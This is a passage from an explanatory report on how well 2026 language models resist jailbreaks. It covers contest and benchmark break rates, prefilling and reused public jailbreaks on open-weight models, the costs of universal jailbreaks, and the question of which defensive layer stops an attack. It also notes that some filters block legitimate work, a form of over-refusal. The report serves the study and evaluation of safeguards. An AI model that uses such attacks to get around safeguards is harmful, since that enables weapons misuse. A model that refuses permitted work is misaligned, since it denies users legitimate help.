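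*Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), an August ranking by the security vendor F5, also puts Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes secret tests in which the US Government Accountability Office obtained an attack plan from each chatbot in under 12 hours. The office ran those tests in the spring, so they don't show that anyone later broke the two models that held in July.

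### Old attacks on open-weight models

Defenses did much worse in FAR.AI's tests of two Chinese open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged and took about 15 minutes of effort. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

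The attack was already public, so DeepSeek could have retrained on it before releasing the new model. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a few examples might have been enough. This failure therefore has little to do with whether defenses generalize to unseen attacks.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. NIST, the US standards agency, had reported that the safeguards of the previous model, Kimi K3, allowed help with developing cyber exploits. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot deliberately made the new model worse at hacking. That can limit the damage from a jailbreak but doesn't make the model harder to jailbreak. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, and with up to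 99.4% when they used prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer for it.

Prefilling is also an old attack, and circuit breakers did very well against it in 2024. Adaptive attackers later broke circuit breakers, but the Kimi result did not require an adaptive attack. A company that runs a closed model can block prefilling even more simply by not letting users write the start of an answer.

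Companies can also keep fixing a closed model after release. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article on terrorist misuse of AI, defines a closed model as one that people can use only through its developer's interface. The developer can update that service or block a user. Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, so a jailbreak that works on those copies keeps working.

### What 100 attempts can do

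Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming contests, publishes the success rate per attack attempt in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The table uses these rates, and its last two columns show the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds. This chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the success rate per attempt, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Model | Test | Break rate per attempt | At least one break in 10 attempts | At least one break in 100 attempts |
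|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | November 2026 contest | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Chemical weapons benchmark | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Chemical weapons benchmark | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | November 2026 contest | 11.4% | 70% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 models to break in the contest, and Nemotron was the easiest. The contest and the benchmark are different tests, so the table doesn't show that Terra is safer than Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on the biological version of the benchmark, where 2.9% of attempts broke it. At that rate, an attacker would have a 95% chance of at least one break in 100 attempts.

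At a success rate of 1.4%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 50 independent attempts. However, each success may produce just one harmful answer, and someone trying to build a weapon would need many.

Real attempts aren't independent, partly because attackers differ, so the true chance could be much lower or higher than the figures in the table. If 10% of attackers know a technique that works 14% of the time and the rest know nothing that works, the average break rate is 1.4%. After 100 attempts each, only about 10% of the attackers will have succeeded, compared with 76% if every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance.

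Gray Swan reports that 4,508 red teamers made 5.7 million attempts in its contest, with a break rate of 2.8%. That is about 1,260 attempts per person, so if everyone had tried equally often and every attempt had had the same chance, practically everyone would have succeeded. Only 1,179 people did, with an average of 133 breaks each. This is probably partly because many people made only a few attempts, but skill must matter too. Gray Swan also counts every message from a user as an attempt, and messages in the same conversation clearly affect one another.

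Attackers become more likely to succeed as they learn. An attacker who sees which changes help can improve the next attempt, and one who finds a working prompt can reuse or share it. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the new contest offers $300,000 in prizes, which gives contestants a good reason to put in this effort.

A provider can lower an attacker's chance of success by suspending accounts. If it stopped an attacker after 20 attempts, a 1.4% break rate would give about a 25% chance of success instead of 76%. The attacker might open another account, but that takes time and may require another payment method or identity. Suspensions can't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

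### Counting harmless requests too

FAR.AI's test included no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have tied for first place. This matters especially for Fable 5 because Anthropic knowingly lets its filters block some legitimate work.

In December, the testing company Artificial Analysis published an index that takes over-refusal into account. The index, described in *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, giving more weight to the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so it leaves out many of the borderline cases where over-refusal is hardest to avoid.

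Four of the index's five parts are existing public evaluations. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is Artificial Analysis's own test of whether refusals survive common jailbreak techniques. Like FAR.AI's test, it measures resistance to known kinds of attack better than resistance to an attacker who studies one particular system. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques later.

It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without safety filters. This is realistic, because an attacker can also run an open-weight model without filters. But a closed model's score reflects whatever its developer has added around it as well as the model itself, so a gap between closed and open-weight scores is not evidence that the closed model had better safety training.

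### Which layer stopped the attack?

The same problem affects the FAR.AI and Gray Swan rankings. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices that developers use against the most serious misuse: removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, controlling who gets access and evaluating it before release. An outside tester usually sees only their combined result.

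If 10% of attacks get past a model's own refusals, and 5% of those also get past its filters, the attack success rate is 0.5%. A model that never refuses, behind a filter that misses 0.5% of attacks, would have the same rate. The two systems would rank the same, even though safety training stops 90% of attacks in the first and none in the second.

Timm and colleagues provide one clue by recording how often the provider's system blocked direct requests before the model wrote anything. The table shows this rate for the more technical half of their requests, followed by the careful estimate of what a universal jailbreak costs.

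| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100%, none found | 100%, none found | 100%, none found | 100%, none found | 100%, none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8%, none found | 80.6%, none found | 19.9%, none found | 5.6%, none found | 80.6%, none found |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8%, $307 | 97.2%, none found | 0%, $393 | 0%, $316 | 0%, $581 |
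| Grok 4.5 | 38.9%, $102 | 80.6%, none found | 2.8%, $136 | 0%, $164 | 0%, $206 |

Biology was the only domain where all four systems blocked most direct requests, and the only one where the random search failed against all four. Gemini blocked almost nothing in the other domains and broke in all of them. This suggests that blocking requests before the model answers helps a lot.

Blocking requests before they reach the model can't be the whole explanation, though. Grok blocked more than a third of chemical requests, but chemistry was its easiest domain to break. GPT-5.6 Sol let nearly all of them reach the model and still held up. Something else must have protected it, such as its training in OpenAI's written policies, its training on known attacks or a check on its answers. The blocking rates also come from undisguised requests, so they don't show which layer stopped the jailbreaks.

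Fable 5 is the hardest case to interpret because its system blocked every direct request before the model could respond, so these requests didn't test the model's own training. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, but Fable 5's perfect record is no evidence of whether this training stops jailbreaks.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses at Anthropic and OpenAI. That is plausible, but the four companies also differ in models, training data and budgets. Comparing two models from the same company removes some of these differences. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-made universal jailbreaks for biology fell from 10 to 0, while the numbers in other domains stayed similar or rose. An improvement limited to biology looks more like the result of a new filter or targeted training than of the model getting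 better at recognizing harm in general.

The rankings also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI gave the companies its full results before publication so that they could fix the weaknesses. Its cost estimates include only the price of queries, but a provider might well suspend a customer who sent thousands of requests about weapons.

Measuring how much one layer of defense helps requires running the same attacks on the same model with that layer on and off. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless the developer gives them special access, as Anthropic did when it let government testers practice on unprotected models. Anyone can run this test on an open-weight model, which helps explain why most controlled experiments on attack-free defenses use small open-weight models rather than the systems most people use.
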